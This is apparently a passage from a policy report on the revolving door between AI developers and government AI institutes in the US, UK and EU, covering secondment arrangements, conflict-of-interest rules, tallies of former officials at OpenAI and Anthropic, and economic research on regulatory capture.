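By November the center, now called CAISSI, still had only an acting director. In March 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer had announced up to $10 million to set up the institute. Its budget is $10 million a year, so its funding seems to have grown little, if at all, while the models it tests have become far more capable. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may value credible tests, or it may prefer a familiar federal body to stricter alternatives.

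The center had also stopped publishing its research. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had ordered the center to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. He asked the administration to let it publish where possible, and pointed to its public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Such evaluations help allied governments and American companies. Under Trump's June order on frontier models, the director of the NSA decides when to share the government's classified assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers.

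Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News. Some critics fear that political appointees could now alter or mute the center's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

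If the critics are right, the industry could influence the center without help from former industry employees. Neither Fall nor Raman came from an AI developer, and the center fell silent while they were in charge. Companies can complain directly to the White House, and officials there can act regardless of who runs the tests. Who staffs the center probably also matters less to American positions in international talks than it did in 2024, because the June order gave the lead on frontier models to the Treasury and the security agencies.

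### How the EU AI Office recruits

The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission, the office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can evaluate those models, demand information from their developers and impose sanctions. One reason the UK hires from developers is that companies share models more readily with testers they respect. That reason matters less in the EU because the Commission can require cooperation, but the Commission still needs staff who know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is incomplete.

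The office was to start with existing Commission staff in 60 of its 140 planned posts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. Its first call for other staff, in March 2024, sought administrative assistants and technology specialists, including research scientists, software engineers and hardware experts. According to ERA Portal Austria (2024), the specialists needed proven technical experience in AI, which could include testing models or working on alignment. Applicants could have gained that experience at a university or a bank as well as at a frontier developer such as OpenAI.

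The EU AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The first member of its AI safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and RAND, a US think tank. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. After the news about Mythos in 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a net gain of only about 15 from the 2025 figure, though the figures are rounded and some of the 35 planned recruits may have replaced people who left.

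For the office's next expansion, due in 2027, DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes it, expects to have about 40 openings for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals (DG CONNECT, 2026). The new staff will be contract agents, who do not have the permanent status of EU officials. Some of the office's specialists may therefore soon be thinking about their next employer, as may UK AISI staff on 24-month appointments.

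The number of its staff who came from industry is unknown. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but that doesn't show who employed them before. If existing Commission staff filled 60 of the 140 posts, as originally planned, at most 80 (57%) went to outsiders, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Former employees of frontier AI developers are almost certainly a much smaller group, but their number can't be estimated from these figures.

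The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that the Commission should hire the AI Office's lead scientific adviser from outside the EU institutions, which were very unlikely to have the necessary expertise already. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still vacant in May 2025. The think tank also said that the UK and US institutes had made hiring people with experience at frontier AI companies one of their key performance indicators. Such a target is easy to measure, but an institute could meet it without getting better at testing models.

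The Commission has also drawn on outside expertise without hiring staff. To draft a code of practice for general-purpose models, it appointed 13 experts and invited about 1,000 participants to comment. The process ran past its deadline of 2 May 2025, partly because participants asked for more time, and large US technology companies were among those who criticised the drafts. Consultation is slow, and companies can use it to press their own interests. But officials know which company a comment came from, so they can allow for its interests more easily than for the assumptions of a colleague who used to work there.

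## How do secondments and part-time advisory posts work?

Most of the people described so far had left their companies by the time they joined a government, but secondees and part-time advisers usually still have a job at the company, shares in it, or both. How much these ties matter depends on who pays them, who gives them instructions, what information they may take back to the company, and whether they return there.

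US law offers several arrangements, and the answers differ from one to the next.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gives instructions | Limits on information | Return to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | The government or nobody; a company salary can continue | The agency | Federal rules against private use of non-public information | Many never leave |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, the home organisation or both | The agency | The same federal rules | Expected, but companies can't take part |
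| NIST guest researcher | Usually the sponsor | NIST and the sponsor agree on a project | Results are public; other firms' trade secrets are normally off limits | Expected |
| Tech Force manager on leave | The government; earlier share awards keep vesting | The agency | The same federal rules | Expected after one or two years |
| Army Reserve's Detachment 201 | The Army for reserve duty; the company for the main job | The Army | Military secrecy rules | The officer never leaves |

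### Part-time advisers and loans in the US

Under the U.S. Code, a special government employee works for the government, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365, or about half of a normal working year. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) includes anyone whom the government expects to stay within that limit. These advisers are subject to most of the ethics rules for ordinary officials, sometimes in a weaker form. But the ban on outside pay for government work doesn't apply to them, so a company can keep paying an executive during their government service. Elon Musk, who also ran the AI developer xAI, had this status in the first months of 2025.

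AI companies can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to lend staff to US federal agencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) limits the scheme to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofits. An assignment lasts up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and ends automatically if the person loses their job with the home employer. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that the agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. Eligibility depends on the employer, so a professor who consults for a developer could still come in through a university. In 2022 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the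 scheme.

The Pentagon has had exchange schemes that accept company staff. The Code of Federal Regulations allows them to keep receiving pay and benefits from their company. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), they must disclose their finances and go through an ethics review, and may not work on procurement or anything else that would benefit the company.

NIST, the parent agency of the American AI institute, describes in *Guest Researchers* a programme in which technically qualified US citizens work with its staff on projects of mutual interest. A for-profit company can sponsor a guest, and NIST, the guest or the employer can end the arrangement at any time. The research results are public, so the employer gets no exclusive claim to them. A NIST agreement bars visiting researchers from projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets,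 unless the agency approves an exception. A developer's engineer could therefore help design a public test method, but would probably need an exception to run it on a rival's unreleased model.

The U.S. Army recruits senior executives to advise senior officers part-time while keeping their civilian careers. In June 2025 it swore in four of them as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201, according to its *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had led research there. Three more executives joined in June 2026, none of whom then worked at a frontier AI developer, according to the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). By then Weil had left his OpenAI post.

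The Army credits the first group with influencing its basic strategies for autonomous systems, among other things. The only evidence of this influence on military policy is the Army's own account of a programme it wants to promote. There is no evidence that the officers' advice changed an American position in international talks on autonomous weapons.

### The Tech Force and the shares question

The US Tech Force is the newest of these arrangements and gives AI developers the most direct way to lend staff. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies (Defense One, *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*, 2025). Most are early-career recruits in two-year jobs. About 60 people had started by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

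Tech Force also takes managers on leave from technology companies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme, wanted more than 100 from firms including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). FedScoop's total of 500 engineers doesn't show how many managers have arrived. OPM says partner companies nominate employees for government service and help Tech Force alumni find private-sector jobs.

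The managers' pay raised a legal problem. Technology companies often pay people partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become fully owned by the employee, in instalments while the employee remains employed. It is a crime for most federal officials to take outside pay for their government work. If the shares counted as such pay, anyone on leave would have to give them up or restructure them.

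The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that shares a company awarded an employee before a government job can generally keep vesting during it, because they reward earlier work. The company must not treat people on government leave better than those on comparable leave, and it should make any discretionary share awards before deciding whom to nominate. A new award during government service could break the law. The opinion doesn't cover executives' more complex pay packages or the issues that start-up shares raise, so it is a better guide for an engineer at Google DeepMind, whose parent is a large public company, than for one at a young AI company with a single line of business.

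In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026), the agency's director, argued for the policy. Federal employees are less than 2% of the American workforce, and he wants the government to bring in people from the rest of it for limited periods. He said that nearly anyone the government would want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that requiring them to forfeit it would be unworkable. The opinion binds the executive branch, and Kupor plans more exchange programmes that rely on it.

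The shares still create a conflict of interest, which a separate law covers. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that people on leave would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that this would be easy and told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time there. As another safeguard, OPM told the Justice Department that these employees would work on discrete technology projects and not make policy. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that recruits from industry would not make procurement decisions.

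### British secondees, advisers and ambassadors

A person on secondment to a British government department remains the company's employee but takes day-to-day direction from the department. The company normally keeps paying the salary, and the two sides agree whether the department will reimburse it. The secondee must keep official information confidential and is expected to return to the company. Civil servants can also be seconded to a company and come back with a better understanding of how it works. None of the UK AISI's more senior recruits in mid-2025 came on secondment.

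A company can also fund experts to work in government without lending its own employees. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes a scheme that used $1 million from Meta to bring British AI experts into government, for work that included national security.

Ministers can also appoint unpaid advisers directly, without the open competition that civil service jobs normally require. In January 2025 the investor Matt Clifford became an unpaid AI adviser (Hersey, 2025, *Investor Clifford, Google DeepMind's Hassabis to advise UK on AI*). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was also advising the UK government, and had previously advised its Office for Artificial Intelligence from 2018. Unpaid advisers cost the public little, but Hassabis's main job is at a company with a large stake in AI policy.

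On 20 November 2025 the UK government named Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, as one of three "AI ambassadors", according to its announcement, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. The others were Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the online bank Monzo, and the economist Simon Johnson. Hadsell's task is to "champion the UK's place at the forefront of AI innovation and security". The announcement listed her DeepMind job as current, so she may hold both roles. It set out no terms for pay, recusal or access to information.

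The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster* cited Hadsell's appointment as a case of the revolving door bringing industry figures into positions of public influence. How much influence it gives her depends on what she does. She wouldn't need confidential papers to give speeches and meet researchers, but if she advises ministers on AI security, she could learn things of value to Google DeepMind, whose models the UK AISI tests. The published job description allows for either role, and there is no public evidence that she has changed a policy.

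The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which followed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI the same year, has no clause on exchanging staff. It provides only that the company "may offer engineering expertise" for projects with government departments and the government's own AI development team. For the UK AISI, it provides for joint research, more exchange of technical information and priority access to the company's frontier models. Engineers from the two organisations could therefore work together closely without anyone changing employer. The memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and lasts 36 months.

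### Who can serve in the EU

The European Commission's seconded national experts normally come from public administrations or international organisations. The Commission can make exceptions for universities and research bodies that don't operate for profit, but not for a company such as OpenAI. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance. During the posting, the expert may take instructions only from the Commission, and must keep its information confidential after the posting ends.

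Company staff can in principle serve as special advisers. Under EU staff rules, these are people whom an institution engages for their special qualifications even though they have another paid job. The post can be paid or unpaid. Advisers must declare their outside interests, and the Commission decides whether these conflict with the work. A developer's researcher could therefore advise a commissioner part-time but could not join the AI Office as a seconded national expert.

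### An engineer on loan for twelve months

A hypothetical example shows where the conflicts arise. An engineer at a large, publicly traded AI developer goes to the American AI institute for 2027, on terms like those in the Justice Department's opinion. In December 2025 the company awarded her 1,200 shares, which vest in 12 equal quarterly instalments. At a steady price of $300 a share, the award is worth $360,000. She has received 400 shares by the time she starts, and another 400 will vest during the posting. If she had resigned to take the government job, she would normally have lost all 800 unvested shares, worth $240,000.

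A secondee may have a government salary and a government manager but still be employed by an AI company. Selling her shares in the company would remove only part of the conflict, because the law also covers the financial interests of an official's current employer. Her ties would be weaker if she resigned from the company. The Office of Government Ethics says that an official has a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year, which can require the official to stay out of matters involving that employer. On a twelve-month posting, that period would last until the end.

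The institute must also decide whether to accept her. The Justice Department noted that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might be wise not to lend it staff, although the law wouldn't require this. The American institute is small and has testing agreements with only a handful of developers, so this advice seems to apply to it. She also probably can't tell her new colleagues everything she knows, because her duty of confidentiality to the company is likely to cover its training methods, which are among the things the institute would most like to understand.

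In June her employer submits an unreleased model for testing. She recuses herself, and the testers lose the colleague who knows best where the model might be weak. The institute also has to keep her out of the project's files and discussions, because she works alongside the testers and could otherwise follow the test. If a serious flaw delays the release and the share price falls by 10%, her 1,200 shares lose $36,000 in value. She may still have influenced the result, because she helped write some of the tests in March.

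Recusal from her employer's tests doesn't cover everything that affects the company. A bad result for a rival could help her employer, and working on the rival's test would show her the weaknesses of its model. Work that names no company could also affect her employer. For example, the government might want a technical brief on which models count as "frontier" models, for use in talks with China. The threshold could decide whether her employer's next model falls under an agreement. OPM's distinction between technology projects and policymaking is little help here, because choosing the threshold involves both.

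In January 2028 she returns to the company, where she still has 400 unvested shares and hopes for a promotion. She is not allowed to share government documents or rivals' test results, but she remembers which attacks the testers rely on and which scores worried them. If the company asks her to prepare its next model for government testing, she could use this knowledge without sharing any documents, and the model might score better without being any safer. She could also use it to fix real weaknesses before release, which would benefit the public. To limit the risk of inflated scores, the institute could replace the tests she worked on, or the company could agree to keep her away from government evaluations until those tests are out of date.

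## How many officials leave for AI developers, and what do they do there?

At least 36 senior officials from the Biden administration had joined OpenAI or Anthropic by August 2026. It's hard to say whether that is a lot, because nobody knows how many officials could have made the same move. Some of them deal with lawmakers, while others sell software to the military or protect their employer from spies. Former diplomats are probably a small group, but they matter most for international talks.

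### The Revolving Door Project's count

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Its publisher, the Revolving Door Project, is an American advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch. The group searched for people who had held government jobs under Biden, judged their seniority by their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. The first version, published on 3 August, had 98 names, and the total passed 100 within a week. The group had probably found more names, so the true total is likely to be higher.

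The tracker's definition of the AI industry covers developers, chipmakers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that back AI start-ups. It therefore counts a former Treasury official at a venture capital fund the same as a former AI official at Anthropic.

The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of the officials on its list and Anthropic 14, together about a third of the total. Meta was third with nine. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, is presumably one of Anthropic's 14. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit a month after the count.

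Thirty-six people could be a small or a large share, depending on the comparison group. If 3,000 senior people left government around the time Biden did, the 36 would be 1.2% of them. But if 30 of the 36 came from a group of 200 who had worked on technology and security, 15% of that group would have gone to just two companies. The tracker can't show which is closer to the truth.

The timing also matters because Biden's political appointees needed new jobs in early 2025, when AI developers were growing quickly. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that their choice is revealing because they could have found work outside AI. This argument would be stronger with figures for how many of their colleagues went to banks, law firms or universities.

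The group clearly aims to keep these people out of senior AI posts in a future Democratic administration, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretation and perhaps with its broad definition of the industry. The individual moves are easier to trust because anyone can check a named person's career.

The tracker covers only one administration, but Trump officials have also joined developers. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the second Trump White House, started at OpenAI that July. In Britain, Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both went on to work with Anthropic. Officials who leave don't always go to a company. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser,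 moved to a presidential advisory council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### What former officials do at developers

| Main kind of work | Person | Earlier government work | Job at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at home | Dean Ball | White House science and technology office | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI |
| Governments at home and abroad | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | White House and federal agencies under three presidents | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic |
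| Foreign governments | Michael Sellitto | National Security Council, State Department | Head of international policy, Anthropic |
| Policy on frontier models | Séb Krier | UK Office for Artificial Intelligence | Frontier policy development lead, Google DeepMind |
| National security policy | Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Head of national security, Anthropic (as of December 2025) |
| Government sales and partnerships | Katrina Mulligan | Defense Department | Head of national security partnerships, OpenAI |
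| Government sales and partnerships | Joel Meyer | Department of Homeland Security | Head of federal civilian work, Anthropic |
| Research | Lucy Lim | NATO, UK civil service | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Company security | Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | Global head of corporate security, OpenAI |

Critics worry most about domestic lobbying, but former officials are only one source of lobbyists. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI enlarged its policy team as efforts to regulate AI spread across the US. Several of its other recent lobbying hires came from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). The number of former officials at a company is also a poor guide to how much it lobbies. Anthropic had hired fewer Biden officials than OpenAI but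 spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

Such hires can even lose a company goodwill. Anthropic annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staff in early 2025, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company then looked for a Republican to run its government relations. Liddell's seat on the board gave it another link to the party, but the Trump administration still put export controls on its models a few months later.

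Ball's job is harder to classify. Statecraft, an interview series about how government works, calls him the organising author of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for federal AI policy. One of the plan's three parts covered international diplomacy and security, so he knows some of the thinking behind American positions. He left the White House in the summer of 2025 and joined OpenAI almost a year later. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that his team studies the risks of frontier models, AI's effects on jobs, and the relationship between developers, governments and society. Ball also expects to work on OpenAI's internal governance, so some of his influence may be on the company rather than Washington.

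Other former officials help sell AI to the government. Mulligan was a senior Pentagon official for special operations before she took charge of OpenAI's national security partnerships. Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. They know how departments buy technology and what those departments worry about. The Revolving Door Project thinks OpenAI's former defence officials could help the company win contracts. This is plausible, but the group doesn't identify a contract that any of them helped win.

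OpenAI offers its services to allied defence and intelligence bodies as well as American ones. An ally that depends on a company's models may be slower to support strict rules for that company, whether or not a former official made the sale.

Some hires have little to do with public policy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Mahairas spent almost 24 years at the FBI before he took over OpenAI's corporate security. Governments may welcome such moves, since they have good reason to want developers to protect their models from foreign spies. But a simple count of leavers would not distinguish security staff like Mahairas from lobbyists.

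Research jobs seem to be less common. Lucy Lim advised NATO on new technologies and worked in the British civil service before she joined Google DeepMind's frontier safety and governance team, according to INSA's *Lucy Lim*. Her degrees are in politics and global governance, and her government experience may be directly useful for research on how to govern AI.

### People with experience of international talks

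A former negotiator may know a government's fallback positions and red lines, but these go out of date, and the confidential ones have to stay secret. It is useful for longer to know the people involved and how talks work, such as which committee settles the wording and when a delegation can still change its mind. Companies want this kind of experience. A Google DeepMind job advert, *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind*, asks for people who have negotiated or influenced international standards and who have a "high-trust network" that includes senior government officials.

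Chhabra has the closest connection to high-level talks. He and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks with China, according to the White House. By December 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the US could control. He asked the government to keep chips such as Nvidia's H200 out of China, and said the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

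This is a documented attempt by a former negotiator to influence American policy on behalf of a developer. Strict chip controls would help Anthropic by slowing down its Chinese competitors. But Chhabra had served in a government that greatly expanded those controls, so he may well have held the same view before he joined the company. The attempt failed on at least one point, since Trump said six days after the hearing that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

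Séb Krier joined the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and became its head of regulation. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*, he also represented the UK at the European Commission, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the Digital Nations, a group of governments that share experience of digital public services. His government work included a review of AI in the public sector and policies for overseeing automated decisions.

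Between leaving government and joining DeepMind, Krier had an independent consultancy and a research post at Stanford, according to the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust's *Sebastien Krier*. He started at DeepMind as an international policy manager, and the Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* says he now leads its policy development on frontier models. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had advised the same government office, so Krier could have had contact with the company while he worked there. But the jobs in between make it less likely that DeepMind had promised him a job.

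Most of what Krier knew about British negotiating positions is probably of little use now, because the UK AISI did not exist when he worked in government and the main questions have changed. He still knows how officials prepare for such meetings and what they need from a company's submission. His colleague Owen Larter, who leads Google DeepMind's policy work, has a team that runs partnerships with governments, and he works to shape AI rules in the US, the UK, the EU and elsewhere, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Owen Larter*.

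In August 2026, Anthropic made Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic says he leads its policy work, its "strategic international engagement" and its relationships with governments worldwide. Cuéllar had been a judge on California's Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He had also served on the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board and co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation. His work on nuclear proliferation may be especially relevant, because some AI industry leaders see nuclear arms control as a model for managing AI (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

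Sellitto, the company's head of international policy, works in the area that Cuéllar now leads. According to the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, he worked at the State Department and later was a director for cybersecurity policy at the White House from 2015 to 2018. Like Krier, he worked at Stanford before joining a developer.

Cuéllar had a more recent oversight role at Anthropic. From January 2026 he was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps elect the company's board and is meant to hold the company to its public mission. He gave up that seat to take the job, and now reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The trust isn't a public body, so this wasn't a revolving-door move in the usual sense, but the hope of a senior job could affect trustees in the same way as officials.

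### The companies' reasons and the critics' reading

Developers say they hire these people for their judgement and experience. Amodei praised Cuéllar's work in public institutions and said she couldn't think of anyone better prepared to work with governments and civil society. A spokesperson told Dastin that the company had chosen a consensus builder. Anthropic gave a similar reason for appointing Liddell, whose career combined technology, public service and corporate governance.

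OpenAI presented Ball as someone who would disagree with it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company would benefit from having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball had publicly criticised both the industry and the government. He said he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution while it was still young.

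Critics see the same appointments as a way to buy influence. The Revolving Door Project argues that former Biden officials bring inside knowledge and are likely to hold power again under a future Democratic president. It says developers close to Trump are also preparing for a change of government. It has included Ball in a series called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration". Financial News (2026) reported that Christiano's appointment led to similar suspicions.

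Both accounts can be true of the same person, since a company may value a diplomat's judgement and also want the diplomat's contacts. Google DeepMind openly asks for contacts in its advert. But a company that wants access doesn't necessarily get the government decisions it wants.

Former officials may also make a company easier to regulate. Someone who has negotiated testing commitments can explain to engineers what governments expect and warn executives when a promise is too vague to meet those expectations. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic, which is subject to such rules, endorsed the bill and later hired him. His record so far fits both the view that the company chose someone who supports regulation and the view that it gained credibility by hiring him.

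The Revolving Door Project's concern about a future Democratic administration is easier to test. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, researchers can check how many people in the tracker return to government, whether they work on AI, and whether they keep financial ties to the companies.

### What a sound measure would need

A better count would start with everyone who left a particular public body, instead of searching companies for former officials. An AI institute could publish how many people leave each year, their grade and type of work, and the kind of employer they join, without naming junior staff. Researchers could do the same for summit delegations, which are small enough to follow person by person and include the people with the most direct knowledge of national positions.

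The count would also have to follow people for several years. If it recorded only the first job after government, it would probably miss both Krier and Sellitto. If it covered only people working at developers on a single date, it would miss those who had already left, such as Aalok Mehta. He held technology policy posts at the White House and elsewhere in government, and also worked for OpenAI and Google, but now runs an AI centre at CSIS, a think tank.

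A comparison group would help show whether work on AI policy makes a move to a developer more likely. Suppose that 50 technical staff leave an AI institute over three years, and 15 of them (30%) join developers. If 12 of 40 AI specialists who left other departments (30%) also joined developers, the institute's staff were no more likely to move than other people with their skills. If only 2 of the 40 did (5%), the institute's close contact with developers would be a more likely explanation for its higher rate, though developers might also want skills that only its staff had.

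Figures on officials who join AI developers should also be compared with the number who stay in government or leave for other jobs. Oliver Jones worked on the Bletchley Park summit as a private secretary in Downing Street and later became the British government's deputy director for international AI policy, according to his biography, *Oliver Jones*. Daniel Remler led AI policy in a State Department office and helped write the department's first technology diplomacy strategy, then joined a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Neither would appear in a tracker of moves to industry, but without counting people like them, no one can calculate what share of experienced AI diplomats the developers have hired.

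## What does research on other industries show about the revolving door?

Officials have long taken jobs in the industries they regulate, and economists have measured how this affected patents, fraud cases and bank supervision. The results conflict. US patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them, but lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined specialist law firms had won larger penalties. The effect seems to depend largely on what future employers want and whether they can see how well an official does the job.

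### Four explanations

Each of these explanations leads researchers to look for something different, though all four could be true of the same person.

| Explanation | What the official does in office | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Favours | Goes easy on possible employers | Leniency towards the firms that later hire the official |
| Showing skill | Works harder and enforces more strictly | Tougher results from officials who later leave |
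| Shared assumptions | Trusts claims and methods familiar from an old job | More missed problems at firms tied to a former employer, even with no money at stake |
| Contacts | Builds relationships with colleagues | A former official who is worth less to a company once those colleagues have gone |

An official may do a company favours without a bribe or even a conversation, after noticing who gets hired. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that open hiring makes this easier, because serving regulators can see that the company rewards leniency.

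Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that the prospect of a company job could make officials stricter. In an invented example, an inspector catches 30 of every 100 serious faults. A year of extra study would raise that to 60, but it would take up free time that she values at $10,000. Her government salary is the same either way, so if she can never leave, she has no financial reason to study. If companies may hire her, they would pay her $40,000 more for the extra skill, and she sees a 50% chance of taking such a job. Her expected gain is then $20,000, twice the value of the free time, so she studies. The public benefits because she catches twice as many faults until she leaves.

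In another version of Che's argument, companies can't judge the inspector's skill directly, so she enforces the rules aggressively to demonstrate it. Both versions depend on companies wanting a skilled inspector. If they would pay the same $40,000 to someone who had overlooked their faults, she would have an equally good reason to overlook faults.

Che even found that some collusion could help the government, because an inspector has to find a fault before she can offer to hide it. Suppose she would find 30 faults without studying, but she studies because she hopes to make such deals, and finds 60. If she makes deals to hide a third of them, she still reports 40, which is more than the original 30, but if she hides two-thirds, she reports only 20.

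*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) models repeated dealings between regulators and public utilities. In the model, utilities have little reason to invest if their managers and the regulators all leave at the same time. Staggered terms and a revolving door can help, because each side can respond to how the other behaved earlier. Researchers often cite the paper for a different idea, that officials enforce strictly to impress prospective employers.

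The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that does not depend on self-interest. Officials may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or know them socially. The "blinders" that Geoffrey Irving said he brought from Google DeepMind to the UK AISI are a similar problem.

### Evidence of favours

The most convincing evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these firms were law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners had little chance to pick easy cases from firms they liked.

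Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra grants per 100 applications. The lower figure allows for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms submitting better applications.

To check whether examiners had simply applied for jobs at firms whose work they already admired, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that examiners could have joined but didn't. Examiners who left were about 5 percentage points more likely to approve applications from other firms in their new employer's postal district. They were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where former examiners often find work, but examiners who stayed in government were not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which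 suggests they were of lower quality.

Federal prosecutors show a similar pattern. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) followed 1,053 prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases between 2001 and mid-2025. Of the prosecutors, 460 later went into private practice, where they could earn far more. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while even a partner with no share of the profits at a top law firm earns roughly $550,000.

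Companies got a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or an agreement not to prosecute, in an estimated 37% of the cases handled by prosecutors who later became private lawyers, and in 30% of other cases. Companies also paid smaller fines when these prosecutors handled the case, and the leniency was clearest when a large law firm represented the company. The estimates account for the district, the area of law and several features of the company, but Miller and Curry don't claim that career hopes caused the difference, because prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random.

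A third group of researchers used the pay records of 22 million US federal employees. Some restrictions on later work apply only to officials whose salary is above a threshold. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that an unusually large number of employees earned just below that threshold, apparently to avoid the restrictions. The regulators among them pursued fewer enforcement actions and lowered the cost of complying with many rules.

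*A Regulator's Career Option* (2026), a later version of this research, looks at agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries. It estimates that about 49% of regulators there responded to the prospect of outside jobs, and that they gave up 7.4% of their potential pay to protect that prospect. The drop in enforcement is better evidence of leniency than the cheaper rules are, since a rule can cost less because it is well designed.

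### Evidence that future leavers can be stricter

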